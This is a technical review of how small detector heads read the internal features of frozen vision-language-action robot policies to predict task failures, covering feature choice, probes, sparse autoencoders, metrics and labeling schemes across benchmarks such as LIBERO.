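# Predicting robot failures from the internal features of frozen vision-language-action models

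## Robot policies, failure detectors and safety critics

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that controls a robot. It takes in camera images, a written instruction such as "put the mushroom on the plate" and, in most designs, the positions of the robot's joints, and outputs a short sequence of movements. Engineers build one by taking a vision-language model (VLM), which has already learned from images and text on the web, and training it further on recordings of robots doing tasks under human control. A VLA is a type of policy, which in robotics means any rule that turns sensor readings into actions.

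These policies fail often, especially on new tasks. *SAFE* (2025), which introduces a failure detector of the same name, reports success rates of up to 80 or 90% on tasks from the training data and 30 to 60% on tasks outside it. A failure detector runs alongside the policy and raises an alarm when an attempt is going wrong, so that the robot can stop or a person can take over. A detector that raises the alarm before the mistake is a failure predictor. A safety critic instead estimates how much harm lies ahead, whether or not the robot completes the task. Detectors and critics can both be very small networks because they can use vectors that the VLA has already computed.

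### One control step

π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, is an example of a VLA. It takes as input three camera images, an instruction and the robot's joint angles. An image encoder turns each image into a sequence of vectors in the same format as the vectors that represent words. The backbone, a VLM with three billion parameters, then processes the image and word vectors together in 18 layers. Each layer outputs a new set of vectors, and these internal vectors are the features. A smaller network of 300 million parameters, the action expert, uses these features and the joint angles to produce an action chunk, which in π0 is a sequence of 50 future actions.

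*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) reports that these steps take 73 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card: 14 for the images, 32 for the backbone and 27 for the actions. On a robot that takes 50 actions a second, the chunk covers one second of motion. The robot carries out the first 25 actions, discards the rest, and queries the model again with fresh images. Slower arms, which take 20 actions a second, carry out 16 actions, so the next query comes after 0.8 seconds.

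The robot acts without new images between queries. If a cup slips from the gripper just after a query starts, the system does not react for about half a second. A monitor that reads the features also gets only one new reading per query. There may also be no lower-level safeguard. In the successor model, *π0.5* (2025), the network's output goes straight to simple controllers that drive the joints to their targets, with no trajectory planning or collision detection in between.

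VLAs differ most in how they produce actions. *OpenVLA* (2024) divides the range of each of seven action dimensions (the arm's movement and the gripper) into 256 bins and gives each bin a token in the vocabulary of a seven-billion-parameter language model. The model outputs about six actions a second, each as seven tokens. This works badly for fast, dexterous control. Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025), in *FAST*, point out that a chunk of actions can then run to hundreds of tokens, with consecutive tokens so similar that the model can do well in training by copying the last one. They compress the chunk first, using the cosine transform that JPEG uses for images, so that the model outputs a much shorter code. π0-FAST is π0 with this kind of output.

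π0 itself, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T models generate the whole chunk at once, by flow matching. The action expert starts from random noise and repeatedly estimates which way to shift the numbers so that they become a plausible chunk:

$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^{\tau} + \delta\, v(A^{\tau}, o)$$

Here $A^{\tau}$ is the half-finished chunk, $o$ the observation, $v$ the network's estimate of the direction and $\delta$ the step size; $\tau$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished chunk). π0 takes ten such steps. π0.5 first learns from FAST tokens and later gains an action expert, which it uses at run time. *GR00T N1* (2025) passes the VLM's features to a separate transformer that takes four steps and produces 16 actions in 64 milliseconds. GR00T N1.7 (NVIDIA, 2026) keeps this design and has three billion parameters. Most VLA backbones now have between two and four billion, according to *OpenEAI-Platform*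 (2026).

A model that generates actions as tokens also gives each token a probability, which a monitor can use as a crude measure of confidence. A flow-matching model has no token probabilities, so a monitor has to use the model's features or the robot's movements instead.

### A frozen policy with a small head

To build a feature-based monitor, researchers usually run the policy on a set of tasks, save its features at every query, and record how each attempt ended. They then train a small network, the head, to map the saved features to a failure score. The VLA stays frozen, meaning that its weights do not change, so adding the head cannot alter how the robot moves unless someone connects the alarm to the controls.

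Detecting failures from a policy's internal features is appealing mainly because it takes little computation. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VLA-TuG, a head with 6.6 million parameters, about 0.2% of the size of the policy it monitors. It adds 0.12 milliseconds to a GR00T policy call that takes 54 milliseconds, and it trains in seven seconds on one graphics card. The alternatives take more computation. A second large VLM can monitor the camera feed, but it is slow. Another method samples several action chunks for the same scene and measures how much they disagree. In the tests for *SAFE*, drawing ten samples instead of one made π0 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST 2.2 times slower.

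The labels are also easy to obtain. *SAFE* needs only to know whether each attempt succeeded or failed. Podolinsky and colleagues also wanted the time and type of each failure, and they had a commercial VLM extract both from video for about a cent per failed attempt. The head doesn't need many examples either. In experiments on one set of ten simulated tasks, *SAFE* trained on 30 of the 50 attempts at each of seven tasks, or 210 attempts in total, whereas OpenVLA learned from 970,000 demonstrations. A head can learn from so few examples only if the features already contain most of the information it needs.

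### Failing and doing harm

Task failure and harm overlap, but neither implies the other. A robot can succeed at putting a bowl in a drawer after sweeping a glass off the table. It can also fail without causing harm, for example by hovering over the bowl until time runs out. A monitor's training labels determine which of the two it detects.

Those labels mostly come from benchmarks, which mostly check whether the robot completed the task. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), the most common benchmark in this field, defines 130 simulated tasks for a robot arm. Each task's goal is a list of conditions on objects, such as a drawer being open or a bowl being on a plate. The simulation ends when every condition is true, so a broken glass makes no difference unless the task's designer included the glass in the list.

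Podolinsky and colleagues sorted failures into ten types. They ran GR00T N1.7 on ten LIBERO tasks, with something blocking the main camera's view in half the attempts. Of the 169 failures, the robot had frozen, looped or hovered in 30%, and had knocked over, pushed away or dropped an object in 18%. They classified only the failed attempts, and in training every moment of a successful attempt counts as a zero, meaning no failure, even when the robot knocks over an object.

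Most failure detectors learn from task outcomes, so they can miss harm that occurs when the task succeeds. Safety critics learn from harm instead, such as collisions or other broken constraints, so they would give an excellent score to a robot that stands still and never completes its task.

Two other simulated benchmarks recur, SimplerEnv and RoboCasa. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) presents SimplerEnv, which simulates two common real-robot set-ups so that researchers can test policies trained on real data. Over about 1,500 attempts, success rates in simulation closely tracked those on the real robots. *RoboCasa* (2024) simulates kitchens, with tasks such as putting a mug under the coffee machine and pressing start. It has 25 basic tasks and 75 composite ones, according to *X-IL* (2025), and *RoboCasa365* (2026) extends it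 to 365 tasks and 2,500 kitchen scenes.

Failures are becoming rare on older tests. On LIBERO-10, a suite of ten long tasks often used in detector papers, OpenVLA succeeded in 54% of attempts and π0 in 85%. π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 fail so rarely there that Podolinsky and colleagues blocked the camera to get enough failures to study.

### Scoring a detector

A rollout is one recorded attempt at a task. At each query the detector outputs a failure score, and it raises an alarm the first time the score reaches a threshold. The failure onset is the moment the mistake becomes apparent or, if there is no single mistake, the moment a human operator would step in. If the robot is merely too slow, Podolinsky and colleagues put the onset at the end of the rollout.

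Seen tasks are those whose rollouts were used to train the detector, and unseen tasks are the rest. The policy may have been trained on both. For LIBERO-10, *SAFE* withholds three random tasks out of ten from the detector, but the policies in that test had already been fine-tuned on LIBERO. Likewise, Podolinsky and colleagues fine-tuned GR00T on demonstrations of all eight of their real-robot tasks, then withheld one task at a time from the detector. Good results on such unseen tasks show that the detector transfers to tasks it wasn't trained on, but not how well it works when the tasks are also new to the policy.

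A toy example with nine rollouts illustrates most of the metrics. Only the highest score in each rollout matters, because crossing the threshold once is enough to trigger an alarm. The four failed rollouts peak at 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and the five successful ones peak at 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the alarm goes off in three of the four failures, a true-positive rate of 75%, and in one of the five successes, a false-positive rate of 20%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true-positive rate (75%) and the share of successes that trigger no alarm (80%), which is 77.5%.

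All these numbers depend on the threshold, but ROC-AUC does not. It compares each failed rollout with each successful one and measures how often the failed one has the higher peak score. That happens in 5 + 4 + 4 + 3 = 16 of the 4 × 5 = 20 pairs here, so the ROC-AUC is 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

None of this settles how far to trust an alarm. In the example three alarms out of four are real, but nearly half the rollouts failed. Let the policy fail only once in twenty attempts, keep the same detector, and the share of real alarms becomes

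$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.75}{0.05 \times 0.75 + 0.95 \times 0.20} \approx 16\%,$$

so about five alarms in six are false. The better the policy, the lower the false-positive rate has to be before anyone will put up with the monitor.

LIBERO stops a rollout as soon as the robot succeeds, while failed rollouts run to the time limit. A detector could therefore get a perfect ROC-AUC just by counting elapsed time. To prevent this, *SAFE* cuts all rollouts of a LIBERO task to the length of the shortest one before computing the metric.

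A detector can also have a perfect ROC-AUC even if all its alarms come too late. Some papers therefore report the average detection time, as a fraction of the rollout. Podolinsky and colleagues go further and count a failure as caught only if the alarm comes at or before the onset. Suppose that in the toy example the rollout peaking at 0.6 had reached only 0.2 when the robot dropped the object, and that the other three failures peaked before their onsets. At a threshold of 0.5, the early true-positive rate is then 50%, compared with an ordinary true-positive rate of 75%.

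They plot this early rate against the false-positive rate $f$, from 0 to 40% only, on the grounds that nobody would deploy a monitor that interrupts more than 40% of successful attempts. The early-detection area is the average height of that curve:

$$\text{early-detection area} = \frac{1}{0.4}\int_0^{0.4} \mathrm{TPR}_{\text{early}}(f)\,df$$

A detector that catches every failure in time without a false alarm scores 100%. In the toy example, the curve is at 25% until the first false alarm, at $f = 0.2$, then at 50% until $f = 0.4$, so the area is 37.5%.

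The scale is easy to misread, because guessing does not score 50% here. Consider a detector whose alarms have nothing to do with the outcome. At any threshold it goes off in the same share of failed and successful rollouts, so its ordinary true-positive rate equals $f$. Its early rate can be no higher, since early alarms are a subset of all alarms. The area is therefore at most

$$\frac{1}{0.4}\int_0^{0.4} f\,df = \frac{1}{0.4}\cdot\frac{0.4^2}{2} = 0.2,$$

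or 20%, and less if some of the alarms come after the onset. An early-detection area of 40% is thus well clear of chance, while a ROC-AUC of 40% would be worse than guessing.

Whatever the metric, the head's only input is the policy's features, which the network learned while being trained to imitate demonstrations. That training did not require it to represent failure or danger explicitly. The earlier web-scale training may still have left the features with a rich description of the scene, including details such as a glass at the table's edge, and a small head might use that description to detect problems even on tasks it never trained on. But a policy may also reach for the wrong cup because its features do not distinguish the two cups, in which case a head that reads those features cannot distinguish them either and will miss the error.

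## Which internal features are read and what they contain

One query to π0 produces far more vectors than a small head can use. Every backbone layer outputs one vector per token, where a token is a patch of a camera image or a word of the instruction. The action expert's last layer alone adds 500, one per action in the chunk at each flow-matching (or denoising) step. The designer of a monitor has to choose a layer, tokens and, if the vectors come from the action expert, a denoising step, then reduce the result to a fixed size. Any of these choices can discard information that would have revealed the failure.

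### Where to read

*SAFE* reads the last layer's vectors, just before the network turns them into actions. In OpenVLA and π0-FAST these are the language model's vectors for the action tokens, and in π0 they are the action expert's vectors. The head therefore gets only the scene information that has reached the vectors for the coming action.

VLA-TuG, the head from Podolinsky and colleagues, reads the backbone at layer 18 (the last) in π0.5 and at layer 16 in GR00T N1.7. They did not compare layers systematically, and *SAFE* leaves combining layers to future work, so there is little evidence for either choice.

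Podolinsky and colleagues separately average the token vectors from the main camera, the wrist camera and the instruction, then join the three averages. Each average has 2,048 numbers, so the head receives 6,144. Averaging takes little compute but can dilute information about small objects. If an image has 256 patches and a glass covers three of them, those three contribute about 1% of the camera's average. The loss may be smaller in practice, because the backbone's earlier layers can copy information about the glass to other tokens.

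*SAFE* tunes how it reduces the feature vectors to one. For OpenVLA and π0-FAST, it tries the first action token's vector, the last one, and the average of all of them. For π0, it chooses among similar options for both the actions in the chunk and the denoising steps, and can also concatenate the first and last vectors. It keeps the combination that works best on held-out rollouts of the seen tasks. For the real robot, it averages the vectors without this search.

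The denoising step affects what the vectors contain. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, examined the action expert of π0.5 on a real robot arm. At the last step, the expert's input is already close to the finished action chunk, and 57 to 59% of the variation in its vectors copies the action it is about to output. A monitor that reads this step therefore partly monitors the robot's movements. At the first step, the input is pure noise, so anything systematic in the vectors has to come from the observation. The backbone runs only once per query, so a monitor that reads it doesn't require choosing a denoising step.

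Landeg and Tambe (2026), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, trained the same kind of head on the backbone's input vectors, on its output vectors, and on its output vectors together with the action expert's. The head learns how much weight to give each token instead of averaging them. For π0.5, the ROC-AUC on 2,772 held-out LIBERO rollouts (135 of them failures) was 98.0% with the backbone's input, 97.7% with its output, and 98.7% with its output plus the action expert's vectors.

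They also let the alarm trigger a recovery move, in which the arm backs up and the policy tries again. They measured how much this raised the success rate on LIBERO-10. The table gives the gains in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. SmolVLA is a small VLA with 450 million parameters.

| Policy | Backbone input | Backbone output | Output plus action expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | +3.0 (−3.3 to 9.3) | +8.7 (−0.7 to 18.1) | +8.2 (0.3 to 16.1) |
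| π0-FAST | +5.8 (0.1 to 11.5) | +7.2 (4.4 to 10.0) | no action expert |
| π0.5 | not run | +1.6 (0.1 to 3.1) | +1.9 (0.2 to 3.6) |

No reading point was clearly best. Landeg and Tambe chose the backbone's output because it is ready before the action chunk, so the head and the action expert can run at the same time.

Heads that read the backbone's input did better than one might expect, given that those vectors come straight from the image encoder and the instruction's word embeddings, before the backbone has related the two. On LIBERO, much of the evidence of failure seems to be visible in the picture, and a head seems to need little of the policy's later processing to find it. But these heads had trained on rollouts of the same 40 tasks, so they could learn what failure looks like in each one. The closest thing to a test on other tasks used MetaWorld, a different simulated benchmark. There,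 a head that read SmolVLA's backbone input and had trained only on medium-difficulty tasks raised the success rate across all 50 tasks by 2.4 to 5.2 points, depending on the controller's settings. Landeg and Tambe did not try the other reading points on MetaWorld.

### The failure zone

*SAFE* plots the policy's vectors with t-SNE, an algorithm that places high-dimensional vectors on a plane so that close neighbours stay close. The algorithm receives no information about which rollouts failed, but when π0-FAST runs LIBERO-10, the vectors from failing rollouts gather in the same region whatever the task. *SAFE* calls this the failure zone. In one example, the vectors stay outside it until the robot drops a pot, then move in. The plot for π0 on LIBERO is similar.

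*SAFE*'s appendix reports that π0-FAST fails on LIBERO mainly when its actions become unstable and the arm ends up in a strange position, out of the camera's view. Almost any image encoder would produce similar features for ten different tasks that all end with the arm out of view. Similar features across failed tasks therefore don't necessarily show that the policy has a general concept of failure.

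OpenVLA usually fails by freezing or shaking somewhere in the middle of a task, so each failed rollout forms its own tight cluster, and these clusters are scattered across the plot instead of sharing a single failure zone. *SAFE*'s heads still reached a ROC-AUC of 72 to 73% on unseen LIBERO tasks with OpenVLA, so a trained head can evidently detect differences that aren't visible in a two-dimensional plot.

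On the real robot, the plot shows no clear separation. *SAFE* ran π0-FAST on 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer and unfolding a cloth, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each. It suggests that the tasks were more diverse, so their failures had no common meaning. The scores are consistent with this explanation, since the better head reached 87% on seen tasks but only 64% on unseen ones. The features distinguished success from failure within a familiar task, but the difference varied between tasks.

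Rollout length may also partly explain the failure zone. Because LIBERO cuts successful rollouts short, a zone of vectors from late in a rollout would look like a zone of failure. On the real robot, successful and failed rollouts of a task lasted equally long, and the zone disappeared. The dropped pot suggests that timing isn't the only explanation, but it is a single example.

### Reading task progress

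A plot shows whatever differences happen to be largest. To find out whether the features contain one particular quantity, researchers fit a probe, a small model that predicts the quantity from the features. The simplest is a linear probe, which outputs a weighted sum of the vector's numbers:

$$\varphi(z) = w \cdot z + b$$

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, used linear probes to look for task progress in a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on VLABench, a simulated benchmark with ten tasks and 500 demonstrations of each. They fitted a separate probe for each layer. Each probe predicted the fraction of time remaining, $\tau = 1 - t/T$, from the average of the layer's token vectors at every moment $t$ of a demonstration of length $T$.

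The probes worked best on early layers, where $R^2$ reached 0.95 at the backbone's first layer. $R^2$ measures how much of the variation in the true values the predictions account for. A value of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value is worse than that.

Whether a progress probe transfers to new tasks depends heavily on which tasks it was trained on. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained probes on every combination of one to nine tasks and tested each on the remaining tasks. The mean $R^2$ rose from about 0.05 with one training task to about 0.37 with three, and more tasks barely raised it. The best combinations reached 0.85, while some stayed below zero even with many training tasks.

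The label is also a crude measure of progress, because it is based on elapsed time in a successful demonstration and keeps increasing even when the robot pauses.

A probe can score well for reasons unrelated to the policy, and different controls rule out different reasons. A large probe, for example, might memorise its training examples. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the progress labels at random and retraining the probes, a control task they credit to Hewitt and Liang's 2019 work on language models. If a probe fits random labels about as well as real ones, its success comes from its own capacity and not from the features. Errors were much lower with the real labels, even for the largest probes. This rules out memorisation, but the probes could still be reading something that correlates with progress, such as how far the arm has moved.

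Bhardwaj and colleagues tested whether progress is just as easy to read from the camera images and joint positions as from π0.5's features. They trained one linear probe on the raw observations from 50 demonstrations of one task and another on the features. On demonstrations of the same task from outside the training distribution, the feature probe had an $R^2$ of 0.81. The raw-observation probe had an $R^2$ of about −2,600, with an average error of 12 on a scale from 0 to 1. This mostly shows that a linear model of raw pixels makes wildly wrong predictions on new images, and doesn't show that an ordinary image encoder would have failed too.

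In a comparison of models, progress was readable from PaliGemma, the VLM on which π0.5 is built, before any robot training. It was considerably easier to read from π0 and π0.5, and fine-tuning on VLABench made little further difference. Web-scale pretraining thus supplies part of the signal, and large-scale robot training strengthens it.

Another control applies the probe to an untrained copy of the policy, to rule out that random weights pass through enough of the input for the probe to work. Ahmed and colleagues tried this on their real robot. A probe on the trained π0.5 could read every concept tested, such as whether the hand was holding an object, while a probe on the action expert of an untrained copy performed at chance.

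### Splitting features into nameable parts

A head can output a high failure score without giving any indication of what is wrong. The numbers in a feature vector don't help, because a network represents more quantities than a vector has coordinates and spreads each quantity over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a network that tries to undo this mixing. It learns a large set of directions $u_i$ and rebuilds each vector $x$ from a few of them:

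$$x \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i u_i, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0, \text{ almost all zero}$$

Each direction is a sparse feature, and $\alpha_i$ measures how active it is. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can name, such as "the gripper is holding the bowl".

Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, analyzed 500 rollouts of OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, of which 51.6% succeeded. They averaged the first-layer vectors of the image tokens and trained an autoencoder with 2,048 sparse features, 64 active at a time. Simple classifiers then predicted each rollout's outcome from the last 40 steps. On 95 held-out rollouts, the ROC-AUC was 81% with the sparse features and 80% with the raw vectors.

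These figures pool all time steps, including late ones, which are easy to classify because almost all of them come from failures. The ROC-AUC was 68% in the first 80 steps and 75% in steps 240 to 319. Even the early figure may partly reflect which task the robot was doing. OpenVLA succeeded in 80% of attempts to put a book in a caddy but 12% of attempts to put two moka pots on a stove, so a classifier can beat chance just by recognising the moka pots.

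Rogers and colleagues also asked whether the alarm came early enough to be useful. They saved the simulator's state several times during each rollout and restarted the policy several times from each saved state. The point of no return is the earliest saved state where the policy succeeds in at most 10% of restarts, both from that state and from every later one. Before that point, the ROC-AUC was 71% with sparse features and 65% with raw vectors, a difference well within the margin of error.

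With the alarm threshold at 0.5, the monitor caught 88% of failures before the point of no return, typically 190 steps ahead in rollouts of at most 520 steps, but it also raised false alarms in 64% of successful rollouts. Raising the threshold to 0.9 reduced the false alarm rate to 14%, but the monitor then caught only 33% of failures in time, typically 70 steps ahead.

Some sparse features were strongly associated with whether a rollout succeeded or failed. Of the 30 rollouts in which feature 480 was most active, 29 failed, across four tasks. This feature tends to be active when the robot has almost stopped moving near the object it should pick up. Rogers and colleagues had a VLM describe what happens when such features become active, then tested the descriptions on new clips. The descriptions identified the right clips with a ROC-AUC of 76%, compared with 58% for descriptions assigned at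 random. Their reliability varied widely, and one description did worse than guessing.

Ahmed and colleagues built a monitor that uses only sparse features with verified names. They trained their autoencoder on individual tokens, whereas earlier work had averaged the tokens first and found that at most one sparse feature in ten was meaningful across many scenes. They wrote a list of concepts in advance and named a sparse feature after a concept only if the concept was true at least 90% of the time the feature was active. The name then had to pass the same test on new episodes. For π0.5 in simulation, the named features covered 42 to 53 concepts per task, while individual coordinates of the raw vectors matched only 13 to 16.

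The monitor tracks how long each named feature has been active and how often it switches on and off. A second monitor, built for comparison, uses the full raw activations with the same labels and the same threshold-setting method. The table gives the ROC-AUC, with the false-positive rate in brackets. LingBot-VLA is a policy for two-armed robots.

| Policy and tasks | Raw activations | Named sparse features |
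|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Spatial | 100% (2%) | 100% (3%) |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Object | 91% (7%) | 89% (5%) |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 92% (7%) | 92% (5%) |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 60% (4%) | 58% (4%) |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 63% (3%) | 72% (2%) |
| π0.5, four LIBERO tasks | 98.8% (6%) | 99.1% (3%) |
| π0.5, real robot, pot and lid | 74% (13%) | 70% (13%) |
| π0.5, real robot, stacking cups | 61% (13%) | 60% (0%) |

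The two monitors are about equally accurate, so using readable names sacrifices little accuracy. Scores for lifting a pot are low because Ahmed and colleagues scored LingBot-VLA only on the opening frames, and 58 of its 91 failures at this task happened later, after both arms had grasped the pot. They used only the opening frames so that rollout length would not reveal whether the robot had failed.

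On the four LIBERO tasks with π0.5, the named features caught 99% of failures and the raw activations 95%. The typical alarm came 10 steps after the failure onset with named features and 25 steps after with raw activations, so both usually detected failures that had already begun. With OpenVLA, a variant of the named monitor raised only 7 to 21% of its alarms before the onset. Ahmed and colleagues consider this a strength because it suggests that the monitor responds to the failure itself and not to incidental differences between episodes, but it is a drawback for someone who wants to stop the robot before it fails. The timing is partly due to the training labels, which marked only the frames after the onset as failure, whereas Rogers and colleagues trained on the final outcome from the start of the rollout.

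The real-robot results are weak. They cover 19 attempts at the pot task and 22 at stacking cups, and the ROC-AUCs in the table are statistically compatible with guessing. An operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, which left little failure data to learn from. The best variant still detected 8 of the 11 failures at the pot task with one false alarm, typically two seconds before the operator stepped in.

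The monitor diagnosed failures poorly even though its concepts had names. A language model used the active concepts to write a short note about each failure, but with OpenVLA the notes identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases. A fixed rule applied to the same record did about as well. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the poor diagnoses to the list of concepts, which doesn't cover every stage of a task.

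### Decodable and used

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that the features contain some information, which the policy may not use. A layer's output contains thousands of numbers, and later layers respond only to some combinations of them. For example, a probe could probably read the colour of the tablecloth from a VLA's image features even if no action depends on it.

To test whether the policy uses a quantity, researchers change it inside the network and observe what the robot does. For a linear probe, the smallest change that raises its output by $\Delta$ is a shift along $w$:

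$$\tilde{z} = z + \frac{\Delta}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w, \qquad \text{so that} \quad \varphi(\tilde{z}) = \varphi(z) + \Delta$$

Bhardwaj and colleagues shifted the first layer of π0.5 in this way, by the equivalent of 20% of the task. If the policy used this signal, it should have produced actions from later in the task. It didn't, and probes on the later layers showed no change in progress either. They tried only one direction, one layer and one size of shift, so the policy may still use progress in some other form.

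Ahmed and colleagues had more success with features for movement. They held a single sparse feature of OpenVLA at a high value while the robot ran. For 12 of 14 movement concepts, this raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. Random activation directions of the same size had little effect. In π0.5, the same procedure moved the arm along the right axis but in the wrong direction. Activating the feature for +x movement cut the share of +x steps from 36% to 6%. This feature accurately predicted +x movement, so a good predictor of the policy's actions is not a reliable guide to how the policy chooses them.

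A failure detector can use information in the features even if the policy ignores it. Such information may even be the most valuable kind, because it can reveal mistakes that the policy's own computation does not detect. Bhardwaj and colleagues found a possible example in their fine-tuned π0.5, which had largely stopped following instructions. When they changed the instruction from "put the pear" to "put the peach", the robot still reached for the pear in all ten attempts. When they instead swapped the positions of the target and another object, it picked up the target in only 3 of 18 attempts.

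Swapping the object in the instruction also hardly changed the output of the first-layer progress probe, so the probe would report steady progress while the robot fetched the wrong fruit. A probe trained at layer 10, with swapped instructions as examples of no progress, did respond to the swap. The middle of the network therefore still contains information about which object the instruction names, even though the robot's actions do not reflect it. The layer-10 probe was less accurate, however, with $R^2$ falling from 0.95 to 0.33.

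Sensitivity to the instruction was near zero in the first five layers, appeared around the sixth, stayed level through the middle of the network and dropped at the last layer. VLA-TuG reads π0.5 at roughly that last layer. A head that reads only the first or last layer could miss a mismatch between the instruction and the robot's behaviour that one reading a middle layer could detect.

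## Training a detector on successful and failed rollouts

A VLA's features may contain many signs of failure, but a detector head has to learn from examples which ones matter. Most detectors learn this from recorded rollouts, some successful and some failed. Failed rollouts are harder to use because they can include stretches where the robot did nothing wrong. If a robot drops a cup halfway through a task, for example, whoever trains the head has to decide how to label the first half.

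### One head for many tasks

Most earlier failure detectors covered a single task each, but *SAFE* trains one head on many tasks together. It saves one feature vector $e_t$ per query and gives each rollout a single label, $y = 1$ for failure or $y = 0$ for success, without recording when the failure happened. At every query, the head predicts the label of the whole rollout from the features so far.

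*SAFE* tries two kinds of head. One is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain feed-forward network, here with two layers and 256 hidden units. It reads one vector at a time and reduces it to a number $g(e_t)$, which the sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps to a value between 0 and 1. The failure score is the running total of these values:

$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma(g(e_\tau))$$

Take two invented rollouts of five steps each. In the first, the robot drops a cup at step 3.

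| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed rollout, output | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Failed rollout, score | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Successful rollout, output | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Successful rollout, score | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

With a threshold of 0.9, the alarm goes off at step 3 of the failed rollout and never in the successful one. The score cannot fall, so one suspicious moment still counts even if the robot recovers, and the score slowly rises during a long successful rollout. A threshold that rises over time can compensate.

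Training minimises the following loss over all rollouts $i$:

$$L_{\text{MLP}} = \sum_i \Big[\, y_i \sum_t (t - s_t) + (1 - y_i) \sum_t s_t \Big]$$

The score at step $t$ is always below $t$. The loss at that step is $t$ minus the score for a failed rollout, and the score itself for a successful one. Summed over the steps in the example, the failed rollout contributes 0.9 + 1.7 + 2.0 + 2.1 + 2.2 = 8.9 and the successful one contributes 2.2.

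This loss weights early steps most heavily, because each output remains in every later total. If $p_\tau$ is the output at step $\tau$ and $T$ the length of the rollout, the loss of a failed rollout equals

$$\sum_{\tau=1}^{T} (T - \tau + 1)(1 - p_\tau).$$

The first two steps, when the cup was still in the gripper, account for 4.5 + 3.2 = 7.7 of the 8.9. Training therefore pushes hardest to raise the score at steps where the robot was doing fine.

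The other head is an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from one step to the next. It has one layer of 256 units, and its score always lies between 0 and 1 and can fall again. Its loss is binary cross-entropy, which *SAFE* prints without the leading minus sign:

$$L_{\text{LSTM}} = -\sum_i \sum_t \big[\, y_i \log s_t + (1 - y_i) \log(1 - s_t) \big]$$

For both heads, *SAFE* gives the rarer outcome more weight and penalises large network weights to limit overfitting. Training runs through the data 1,000 times and usually takes less than a minute on one graphics card. At run time, either head adds less than a millisecond per query.

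On seen tasks, the MLP's ROC-AUC averaged 81% across four simulated set-ups, and the LSTM's averaged 82%. A method that trains no network also reached 81%, by checking whether a new vector lies closer to stored vectors from failed rollouts or to those from successful ones. The trained heads have a clearer advantage on unseen tasks. *SAFE*'s code and its recorded rollouts from two real robot arms are public, and later papers use both heads as baselines.

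### The start of a failed rollout

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the VLM GPT-5.2 to mark when failure began in videos of failed LIBERO-10 rollouts. On average, failure began 40% of the way through the rollout with OpenVLA and 48% with π0. A rollout-level label marks every step of a failed rollout as failing, even though nearly half of the steps typically come before anything has visibly gone wrong.

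Park and colleagues call this label noise, as do Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) in *FailureSpot*. Both papers argue that it blurs the boundary between normal and failing behaviour. When Park and colleagues relabelled the steps before the onset as successes, the two groups of points in a t-SNE plot overlapped much less.

These labels are wrong if the score should indicate whether the robot is failing now, but correct if it should predict whether the attempt will eventually fail. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) interprets the score in the second way. If the first steps of ten failed and ten successful rollouts produce the same features, a score of 0.5 minimizes cross-entropy and is the correct estimate of the chance of failure at that point. The score can rise once the features differ. Temporal-difference training, a reinforcement learning method used for some safety critics,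 estimates the same kind of quantity.

The MLP's loss is linear in each output, so the best output for ambiguous features is close to 0 or 1, depending on which outcome has more total weight. Features that appear only slightly more often in failed rollouts would still get an output close to 1.

A head that predicts the final outcome can also do well by recognising difficult tasks. With π0-FAST on LIBERO, *SAFE*'s MLP caught 40% of failures after the first time step, when the robot had hardly moved. The starting scene may have shown that the attempt would go badly, or the head may have recognised a type of scene where this policy often fails. Both would give a useful warning without detecting a mistake in progress.

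### Training only on what comes before the failure

VLA-TuG is meant to warn of a failure before its onset. Podolinsky and colleagues argue that vectors from after the onset teach a head to recognize attempts that have already failed rather than ones that are about to fail. They therefore label every step up to the onset as failing and leave the later steps out of the loss. Labeling the later steps as successes would give the head contradictory examples, because the robot has already failed by then.

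They compared this scheme with three others. The table shows how each scheme labels a failed rollout (1 for failing, 0 for normal) and the resulting early-detection area in per cent. All four schemes label every step of a successful rollout 0. The LIBERO-X results are for GR00T N1.7 on 218 tasks from that simulated benchmark. "New skill" means that they withheld every task that needs a particular skill, such as stacking. The LIBERO-10 results are for π0.5.

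| Scheme | More than about 2.4 s before onset | Last 2.4 s before onset | After onset | LIBERO-X, seen | LIBERO-X, new skill | LIBERO-10, seen | LIBERO-10, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-onset (VLA-TuG) | 1 | 1 | left out | 67.8 | 39.0 | 75.1 | 47.9 |
| Trajectory (*SAFE*) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 52.1 | 21.6 | 77.6 | 52.0 |
| Onset | 0 | 1 | left out | 46.4 | 25.5 | 73.3 | 45.4 |
| Post-onset | 0 | 1 | 1 | 30.6 | 17.0 | 73.5 | 50.2 |

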